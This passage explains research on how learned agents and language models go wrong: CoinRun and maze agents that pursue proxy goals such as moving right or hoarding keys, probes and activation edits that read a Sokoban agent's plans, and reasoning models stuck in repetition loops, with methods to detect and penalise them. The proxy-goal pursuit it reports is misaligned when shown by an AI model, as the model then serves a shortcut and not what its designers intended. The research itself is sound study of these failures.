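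The number of coins collected does not show whether an agent is seeking the coin or just heading right, because an agent heading right will run into some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for an agent serving as a baseline for accidental collection. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and the researchers saw it continue past the coin.

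Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agents were heading for. In training, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall or just to move right. The researchers made the wall passable. On all 114 occasions when an agent reached the wall, it kept going through it, which supports the explanation that the agents had learned to move right.

Looking inside the agent would have suggested the first. PPO trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. As with the importance maps in Pong, a reasonable reading of the network's internals would have led to the wrong prediction about behaviour.

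Another of their experiments used a maze with keys and chests, in which opening a chest uses up a key and only chests earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys they already had, displayed in a corner of the screen.

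### Telling the two failures apart

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the path comes from pursuing some goal and one in which it comes from a policy chosen without regard to any goal. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

*P*(path | agent) = Σ *P*(path | goal) × *P*(goal),

*P*(path | device) = Σ *P*(path | policy) × *P*(policy).

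If the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher, the test counts the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

The test was run in a small maze where any open square could be the goal. One policy always went to the goal's old location. Based on its path, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was an agent, although it had missed the real goal. Another policy had memorised the route from one starting square and moved at random elsewhere. When it started on a different square, its path gave only a 7 percent probability that it was an agent.

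The researchers designed these policies themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. They did not apply it to CoinRun, where it remains unclear whether "move right" is a goal. The agent could be trying to get as far right as possible, or following a rule such as "step right, and jump if something is in the way". A level where the agent must first go left to get further right would help distinguish the two, because an agent following the simple rule would get stuck.

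For the Atari games, the equivalent would be to record agents' movements and actions on each variation, as well as their scores. A Pong agent that smoothly follows a frozen paddle has kept its skill but is using the wrong cue, whereas one that moves at random may just be failing to interpret the screen.

### Training on varied levels

Varying the layout and appearance of CoinRun's levels did not prevent the problem, because the coin's position also had to vary. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much better at going to it, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

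Agents in mazes needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area in which it could appear. The agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

The *HackAtari* paper compared PPO agents trained on the original game with PPO agents trained directly on the variation. In Pong with the lazy enemy, agents trained on the original game scored −12.6 and those trained on the variation scored 18.1. In Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze, the scores were 456 and 2,228. PPO can therefore learn these variations, so the drop did not happen because the game had become too hard for it. The experiment does not show whether training on one variation helps with others.

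*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of these games again performed worse on most variations, including simplifications and changes to how characters look. The researchers suggest varying the rules and graphics throughout training as a remedy, which their faster software makes practical, but they did not test it. They also caution that some variations change the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score on those may not mean the agent had learned a shortcut.

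### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

Another approach is to give the agent a description of the objects on the screen. In the 2025 study, this largely protected agents from colour changes. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, at 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large drops. Two types of agent that received simplified images of the objects scored zero in Freeway with stopped cars, after scoring 33 on the original.

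*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem is how such agents receive positions. Most get coordinates measured from a corner of the screen, so they have to learn how to respond to an object five pixels to their right separately for each place they might be. The researchers measured positions from the player instead, so the network receives the same coordinates for that object wherever the player is.

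Two types of network trained with screen coordinates lost 30 and 62 percent of their performance on HackAtari variations of ten games. When trained with coordinates relative to the player, they lost 4 and 7 percent.

However, an ordinary PPO agent that learned from pixels also lost only 7 percent in this experiment, far less than the 2025 results suggest. Derstroff and colleagues used a different set of variations and took the lowest possible score, rather than the score from random play, as their baseline. The average drop therefore depends heavily on which variations researchers choose and how they measure it. The same pixel agent lost 88 percent when the researchers just shifted the picture, while the agents with relative coordinates were almost unaffected.

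With relative coordinates, an agent does not have to relearn the same response in different places, but the shortcut in Pong remains. The opponent's paddle still indicates whether the ball is above or below the agent's paddle, so the agent could still learn to follow the opponent's paddle.

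## A Sokoban agent that walks in circles before it moves the boxes

The Pong agents looked skilful until researchers froze the opponent's paddle, whereas an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has a routine that looks pointless but seems to help it. It often begins a level by walking in a small circle back to where it started without touching anything, even though it loses points for each step. Like the wasp that turns round inside her burrow, the agent seems to gain something from the repetition, in this case time to work out where the boxes should go.

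In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this is obvious. Each level in these experiments has four boxes, four targets and some walls in an 8-by-8 playing area.

### An agent without a built-in planner

Programs for such puzzles usually combined a model of the game with a planning algorithm. Guez, Mirza and colleagues used neither in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained a recurrent network called DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), which keeps a set of numbers, its activations, for every square of the board and updates each square's activations using those of nearby squares. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. The network carries its activations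 from one move to the next, so it can spread a calculation over several moves.

The training was model-free, meaning it used no model of the game. The network could still have learned to plan, unlike the model-free agent in the lever example, which acted only on cached values.

Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 percent of a set of levels it had not trained on. To test whether extra time helped, they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This improved its results on harder levels by about 5 percent.

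An agent with many good rules of thumb might also pass these tests, so later researchers studied the agent's activations and its habit of walking in circles before it moves the boxes.

### What the circles do

For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC agent for two billion steps. On medium-difficulty levels, they recorded 13,702 cycles, which are sequences of moves that start and end in the same game state. Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level.

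The agent lost 0.1 points for each step and gained 10 for finishing a level. A four-step circle therefore loses 0.4 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. The real threshold is considerably higher, because training also discounted rewards by 3 percent for each step of delay. Circling is therefore worthwhile only when the agent would otherwise be fairly likely to make a push that leaves the level unsolvable.

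If the agent circles to gain computing time, it should circle less when it gets that time in another way. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by holding the agent still for six steps at the start. About 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared, and the share of levels solved rose by 4.7 percentage points, to about 81 percent. Across all levels, the agent solved 6.9 percent that it had failed without the extra time, and failed 2.2 percent that it had solved without it.

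Without the extra time, the agent had failed the newly solved levels because it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In many of these levels, a badly chosen first box blocks the rest.

In another experiment, the researchers waited until the agent was about to start a cycle, then held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have lasted. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels. So in most cases the walking itself did not affect the moves that followed.

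The original agent had no way to stand still, so the researchers also trained new agents that could wait. When the penalty for waiting was smaller than the penalty for moving, the agents replaced many of their circling steps with waiting, while the combined number of circling and waiting steps stayed roughly constant. Taufeeque and colleagues describe performance as similar across these agents, although the share of levels solved fell from 70 to 60 percent.

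These results show that the agent uses the circles to pass time, but a fixed routine could pass time too. Suppose certain layouts triggered a five-step stalling routine. Holding the agent still would use up those steps, and the agent would wait instead of walking if waiting carried little penalty. To rule this out, researchers need to know whether the agent stalls when its plan is unfinished, which requires a way to read the plan.

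Not all of the agent's loops are useful. In one level, the agent keeps removing one box from a target to make room for another, indefinitely. Once a level has become unsolvable, it also circles until time runs out, though no other move would help by then.

### Reading a plan with a linear probe

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for plans inside a DRC agent. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, without changing the network.

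One of their probes predicted, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer *k*, the probe multiplies the square's activations by a set of weights and adds up the results:

score(*k*) = *w*ₖ · *g*,

where *g* is the list of 32 activations for that square in one layer and *w*ₖ is the list of weights for that answer. The highest score wins. Suppose a square had only two activations, (3, 1), and the weights were (1, −1) for "right" and (0, 1) for "never". The scores would be 3 − 1 = 2 for "right" and 1 for "never", so the probe would read "right".

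To train the probes, Bush and colleagues let the agent play 3,000 levels and labelled each square with what the agent later did there. A second set of probes predicted the agent's movements. A probe might succeed by working out the solution itself, so the researchers trained comparison probes on the picture of the board, and these did far worse. The activations therefore contained information about future moves that such a simple probe could not get from the board.

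Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also changed as the network ran. In one level, the first route took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few passes through the network, a longer route had replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, the route changed to go round it.

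These are selected examples, mostly from levels that the researchers designed, but they also measured the improvement over 1,000 levels. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, and compared the plan after each pass with what the agent eventually did. The match improved steadily over those passes.

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to study the circling and scored the plans with F1, which falls if a probe misses moves or predicts moves that never happen. At the start of a cycle, the plan's F1 was 51 percent, compared with 68 percent at the same point in levels where the agent was not circling. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them.

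So the agent tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan improves as it circles. This counts against the circling being a fixed routine that depends only on elapsed time. The evidence is still correlational, since difficult layouts might separately cause both poor early plans and stalling. A more direct test would be to write a finished plan into the agent's activations and see whether the circling stops.

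The agent may not keep track of whether it is stalling. A probe trained to detect whether it was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for always answering yes. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theory of how such behaviour can arise. Training on reward alone can favour steps that change only the agent's internal state, if they lead to better actions later.

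### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the activations it reads might predict the agent's moves without causing them. Editing those activations is a stronger test, because if they guide the agent, its behaviour should change in the way the edit specifies.

Bush and colleagues edited a square by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

new *g* = *g* + *w*ₖ.

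In the example with two activations, adding the weights for "never" changes (3, 1) to (3, 2). The score for "right" falls to 1 and the score for "never" rises to 2, so the square's label is now "never".

They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. Their edits marked squares along the short route "never" and put a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. The table shows the success rates for these edits and for random edits of similar size, over 200 levels of each kind.

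| Route edited | Layer | Edits from trained probes | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits are a necessary comparison because almost any disturbance can divert an agent. Their success rates varied widely between sets of random weights, but on average they succeeded much less often than edits made with the trained probes.

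Writing "down" next to the agent seems to do more than command its next move. The researchers specified only the first part of the long route, and the agent found the rest and finished the level. In the examples they show, the decoded plan for the remaining squares also changed.

Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the agent saved during training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. This fits the planning explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many abilities improve together during training.

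Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of the editing test on about 24,000 moments from standard difficult levels. The first column of figures below shows how well each probe predicted the future, and the second shows how often editing the activations changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
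| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing what it read had almost no effect. Its predictions alone would not have revealed this, because they were about as good as those of the probe for the agent's direction and not much worse than those of the probe for the boxes.

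Some edits failed because they required pushing a box where it would get stuck, which the agent often resisted. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5 percent. When they stopped editing, the agent usually left the inferior route for a better one, whereas a script would have kept following it.

### How the network builds a route

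In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one activation per square, and 59 of them carry parts of the plan. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box down from there.

To test whether these channels mattered, the researchers erased the information the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

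Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the earlier probe on the same generous measure. The earlier probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. A failed edit can therefore mean that the probe identified the wrong activations, so it does not prove that the network has no plan.

The weights between the channels show how the network builds a route. It starts short segments at the boxes and the targets, then extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the other. When the researchers forced the negative values at one wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.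 They found similar channels and connections in four more agents trained from scratch.

Whether this amounts to planning depends partly on the definition. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate their consequences and act on them. The 2024 study found good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but no sign that it compares several complete plans by their value. The 2025 study argues that the erasing and the competition between directions serve as evaluation.

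That evaluation is crude. The agent usually takes short routes, as it should when every step loses points, but it takes them because they tend to connect first. When the researchers started the network with two routes that were each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

### Where the plans fail, and what the method can miss

The plans work less well outside the training levels. Taufeeque and colleagues built levels in which the agent has to push boxes through a long zigzag of corridors, a laborious task but not a difficult one. To run the network on boards larger than 10 by 10, they replaced its output stage with probes that agreed with the original on about 78 percent of moves. The agent solved every zigzag up to 15 by 15 squares but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however long it had to think.

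The follow-up study found that the agent fails on large boards because the activations fade as a route gets longer, so a long plan disappears before its two ends meet. Strengthening the relevant weights by a factor of 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The agent's planning can therefore work on small boards and still fail on large ones, so a failure on a large board is no evidence that the agent does not plan on a small one.

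Sokoban and DRC also suit this method unusually well. The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers knew where to look for plans about that square. They also guessed correctly that the plan would consist of directions in which to push boxes. In another network, a plan might take a form that nobody thought to probe for. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but both are small programs that play on grids.

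Editing also tests less than devaluation does. It shows that the agent uses a plan to get boxes to targets, but not that it would stop if the targets became worthless. Like many programs with frozen weights, it would presumably keep filling them, so it may be inflexible about its goal even though it can change its route.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used the DRC agent to test whether AI systems can do this sort of research. They gave teams of language-model agents a trained copy, but no access to the internet or the published results, and asked them whether it formed plans. On average, the teams recovered 75.8 percent of the 11 main findings of the 2025 study, which Chung had worked on with Bush. They were better at finding probes that worked than at using them to change the agent's behaviour, and they missed that it plans from both ends.

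In language models too, probes can predict an output from activations even when editing those activations does not change the output as expected. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a test in which probes could partly predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The researchers then replaced the activations at that point, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had already selected an animal by then, the swap should have made it name the other one. It did not have that effect, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably not planning the word in advance.

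## Reasoning models that repeat the same text

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers. Writing gives it more time to work on the problem, as walking in circles gives the Sokoban agent more time to plan. The chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Sometimes the model gets stuck and uselessly repeats the same sentence until it reaches its length limit.

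How often this happens depends partly on how the software picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up a fifth of the time. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities before the draw:

new *pᵢ* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

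### How repetition reinforces itself

In 2020, Ari Holtzman and colleagues described "text degeneration", in which language models produce bland, repetitive text at low temperatures. They noticed that repetition seemed to make further repetition more likely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by giving a language model a sentence they had repeated up to 100 times and recording the probability of each word.

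When text was repeated once, the model gave more than 90 percent of the words a higher probability than it had the first time. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. The effect was strongest for ordinary sentences but also appeared in strings of random words. Because the researchers had written the repetitions, the experiment shows that repeated text is enough to make a model favour more of it, even when the model didn't write that text.

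Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An attention head is a part of the network that draws information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a document has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the model has just written "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. This is useful for names, but in a repeated sentence every token has an earlier match to copy from.

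*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurements to eleven newer open models and 200 repetitions. By the last repetition, the typical odds in favour of the next repeated token ranged between about 400 to 1 and more than 60 million to 1, depending on the model.

They also worked out how likely a loop is to last. If *Qⱼ* is the chance that the model completes the *j*-th further copy once it has completed the ones before, then

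P(at least *m* more copies) = *Q*₁ × *Q*₂ × … × *Qₘ*.

If the chance of breaking out stayed constant, as in the calculation for Brockmann's wasps, every loop would eventually end. In a text loop, however, the chance shrinks. Suppose it starts at 30 percent and halves with each further copy. The chance that the loop never ends is then 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.925 × …, or about 0.51.

A common setting called top-p can make it impossible for a model to stop repeating itself. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and discards the rest. Once the repeated token alone reaches 0.9, the software discards every other token. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 repetitions for every token in half of the test sentences to reach 0.9.

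Turning top-p off leaves a model some chance of breaking out of a loop, but often does not help in practice. At a temperature of 0.6 with top-p off, two models still looped up to the length limit in 53 and 40 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and lists, compared with 59 and 54 at their recommended settings.

### When loops start

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why the first repetitions occur. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures.

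The researchers counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent of responses by this rule, but in 49 percent when the rule required only ten tokens repeated ten times. The researchers read the extra cases and found that nearly all were harmless, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

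Every model looped at low temperature, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its greedy responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues concluded that imperfect learning was a main cause. The same student looped on 51 percent of attempts at hard problems and 13 percent of attempts at easy ones.

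Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it, and they found the answer more often on easy problems.

### A hard step next to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that imperfect learning can produce loops. In the first, the next step in a solution is hard to learn but repeating an earlier step is easy.

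Suppose that at some point in its solutions, the teacher restates a known fact with probability *p* = 0.3 and otherwise takes the correct next step. There are *n* = 5 possible next steps, each correct in a fifth of the training examples. The teacher can tell which is correct, but the student cannot. Training adjusts the student's probabilities to minimise

−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*) × (log *q*₁ + … + log *qₙ*),

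where *q*₀ is the student's probability of restating the fact and *q*₁ to *qₙ* are its probabilities for the next steps. The minimum is at

*q*₀ = *p* = 0.30 and *q*₁ = … = *q*₅ = (1 − *p*)/*n* = 0.7/5 = 0.14.

The student and the teacher both move forward with a total probability of 0.7. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable option, which for the teacher is the correct step, at 0.7. The student splits the 0.7 evenly among five possible next steps, so each gets 0.14, less than the 0.30 for restating the fact. The student therefore restates the fact, and if this leaves it in the same position as before, it will do so again. With only two possible next steps, each would get 0.35 and the student would move forward, though it might choose the wrong one.

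Raising the temperature makes the student restate the fact less often. By the formula for temperature, it does so 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48 percent at 0.5 and 30 percent at 1. At every temperature, though, only one in five of its forward steps is correct, because sampling gives the student no information about which step to take.

Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion, which is slightly misleading because the calculation does not include risk. The repeated step is the most likely only because its probability is not divided among several options.

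A test of the idea used a small network trained to find routes on maps. Each map had a start, a hub and five branches, with the goal at the end of one branch. The training routes moved towards the goal 70 percent of the time and jumped back to the start 30 percent of the time. The network could not learn which branch to take, so under greedy decoding it often bounced between the start and the hub. It reached the goal on only 5.5 percent of maps, compared with the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

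One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses shows something similar. The problem was to pair twelve letters to make six two-letter words, and the model got stuck restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response off where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. Each model also wrote 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7. Another language model judged that 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's.

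### The same small error each time

The second mechanism does not require a hard step. In another set of maps, the training routes took one of the five branches at random and returned to the start whenever they reached a wrong end. A network that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the hub. The trained network came close, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next. If a branch had a probability of 0.21 on one visit, it was likely to be slightly more probable than the others on the next visit too, and greedy decoding would take it again.

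The top-ranked branch stayed the same between consecutive visits 80 percent of the time. The second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding does not take, also stayed the same 60 percent of the time, which suggests that the network wasn't just favouring the branch it had last taken. Pipis and colleagues call this pattern temporally correlated errors. With greedy decoding, the network reached the goal on only 44 percent of maps and took its most-used branch about 12 times per route.

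They saw a similar pattern when OpenThinker3-1.5B tried to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, several times over.

### Why temperature is only a stopgap

When the errors were correlated, raising the temperature let the network reach the goal on about 99 percent of maps, and at a temperature of 1 its routes were as short as a perfect student's. The errors were small, so a little randomness was enough to make the network try other branches.

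Raising the temperature worked less well when the step was hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues made a version of the first task in which the training routes sometimes tried wrong branches, so that the network could learn to explore. At a temperature of 1, the network reached the goal on 72 percent of maps, but its routes averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect student. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. A higher temperature can therefore get a model out of a loop without fixing the learning error that led to it.

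### Number loops and statement loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) designed 700 problems to provoke loops. Some require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places, and others require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The researchers distinguish number loops, in which the model repeats a group of digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

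Repeated digits can be correct, as in 1/3 = 0.333…, so an experimenter has to know how many digits the task needs. Duan and colleagues counted repeated digits as a number loop only when they ran to more than 500 tokens, because no problem required more than 500 digits.

The table shows how often some of the models looped on these problems. The open models (the first six rows) ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty.

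| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But within each of the two open families in the table, statement loops become rarer as the models get larger, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. Number loops do not become rarer with size. Differences between families are large enough to hide the effect of size, since Qwen3-8B produced far fewer statement loops than the DeepSeek model with four times as many parameters.

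Models without reasoning training also often fell into number loops, but rarely into statement loops. This fits the explanation that reasoning models learn to restate and recheck their work, which gives them easy steps to repeat.

### Repeated meaning before repeated words

Duan and colleagues also compared hidden states, the activations that a network computes for each token, across successive rounds of a statement loop. The states for the same word, such as "But", grew more alike until they were almost identical. This is partly to be expected, because nearly identical text tends to produce nearly identical activations.

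In the researchers' examples, the model was already going over the same ideas before it began repeating itself word for word. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a response into 200 groups with similar averages. The model began cycling through the same few groups while it was still wording its sentences differently. Many of these sentences expressed doubt and began with words such as "Wait" or "Maybe".

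If this happens regularly, it should be possible to predict a loop. Duan and colleagues trained a linear classifier, similar to the probes in the Sokoban experiments, to give each sentence a score *xᵢ* for how much its hidden state resembled those inside loops. They then kept a running total:

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *r*),

where *r* is the average score in responses that do not loop. One unusual sentence raises the total only briefly, but a series of them keeps pushing it up. The system raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

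Across eight models, the system caught 64 to 76 percent of statement loops before they began, typically about 40 to 50 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of responses that never looped, which is a serious drawback where loops are rare. If 50 of 1,000 responses looped, and the system caught 74 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 24 percent, it would correctly flag 37 responses and wrongly flag 228. Only about one alarm in seven would be real.

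### Can a model tell that it is looping?

Loops are easier to detect once they have started. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) divided responses into paragraphs and marked a paragraph as useless if it meant almost the same as an earlier one. On a set of difficult science questions, such paragraphs made up 57 to 63 percent of the tokens that three small reasoning models wrote under greedy decoding.

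The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the blank line after each paragraph. For a 7-billion-parameter model under greedy decoding, the classifier distinguished useless paragraphs from normal ones with about 90 to 94 percent accuracy. When their system detects two useless paragraphs in a row, it cuts the response off and prompts the model to finish within a limited length. On the science questions, this shortened the model's responses by 54 percent, and its accuracy fell from 45 to 42 percent. At a temperature of 0.6, the responses became 14 percent shorter and accuracy did not change.

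The evidence supports the claim that the hidden state contains information about the repetition, which is weaker than Xie and colleagues' description of the models as "self-aware" when trapped in loops. Such information is to be expected, because the repeated text is in the context. Like some of the Sokoban probes, the classifier may be reading information that the model does not use to generate its output. Whatever information the model has about the loop is usually not enough to end it.

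### Penalties for repeating

The usual remedy is to lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty lowers it by a fixed amount no matter how often the token has appeared, while a frequency penalty grows each time the token appears. A third kind, usually called a repetition penalty, rescales the token's score.

A fixed penalty can be too weak to break an established loop. Suppose the repeated token has a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. A typical penalty might divide those odds by about 7.4, which leaves a probability of 0.93. With top-p at 0.9, the model could still pick only the repeated token. Chen and Wang prove that a penalty has to keep growing with each repetition to guarantee that the model leaves the loop.

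Stronger penalties also suppress repetition that the task requires. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a frequency penalty cut a model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems from 91 to 44 percent, although a presence penalty had little effect there. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that a strong repetition penalty made one of Google's Gemma 4 models write broken code. After using the command `writeln!` several times, the model switched to `writable!`, which does not exist.

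A method called DRY ("don't repeat yourself") is more selective. It penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) reports that DRY reduced verbatim repetition by 47 percent without significantly lowering a 70-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

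Chen and Wang dispute that DRY is harmless. In their tests it lowered accuracy on GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because correct solutions constantly reuse expressions. They used smaller models, so both results could be right.

They also found that DRY misses some loops. To protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so the penalty stays small in text where these are frequent. All 199 loops that continued despite DRY in their tests had at most seven tokens between such marks. Chen and Wang added a penalty that grows with the number of copies instead of their length. Across 1,800 attempts at structured output, this reduced the loops that reached the length limit from 150 to 0. But when a user asked for the same text to be repeated many times, the success rate fell from above 90 percent to about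 10 percent, both with DRY alone and with the added penalty.

### Changing the model

Training can instead target the point where a loop begins. In *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), Liquid AI collected looping responses and found the first token of the first repeat in each. It then trained the model to prefer other plausible tokens at that position, while keeping its other probabilities nearly constant.

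On difficult mathematics and coding prompts, the share of responses that looped fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent in an early version of one of Liquid AI's own models. In Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, it fell from 22.9 to 1 percent under greedy decoding. However, too much training degraded the models and often created new loops.

Before the training, Liquid AI's model scored better at higher temperatures, but afterwards it scored best near greedy decoding, so much of the apparent benefit of higher temperatures had come from avoiding loops.

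Lazaridis and colleagues directly edited the weights of Gemma 4 models, which tend to get stuck on long lists. When one of them listed the 88 constellations, it gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 onwards. Small edits, which in one model changed only two neurons, reduced loops across four models from 46 to 12 of 384 responses. These tests used prompts and random seeds that the researchers had not used to choose the edits. When they allowed longer responses, however, the two larger models often kept correcting themselves about facts that they could not recall and the edits could not supply.

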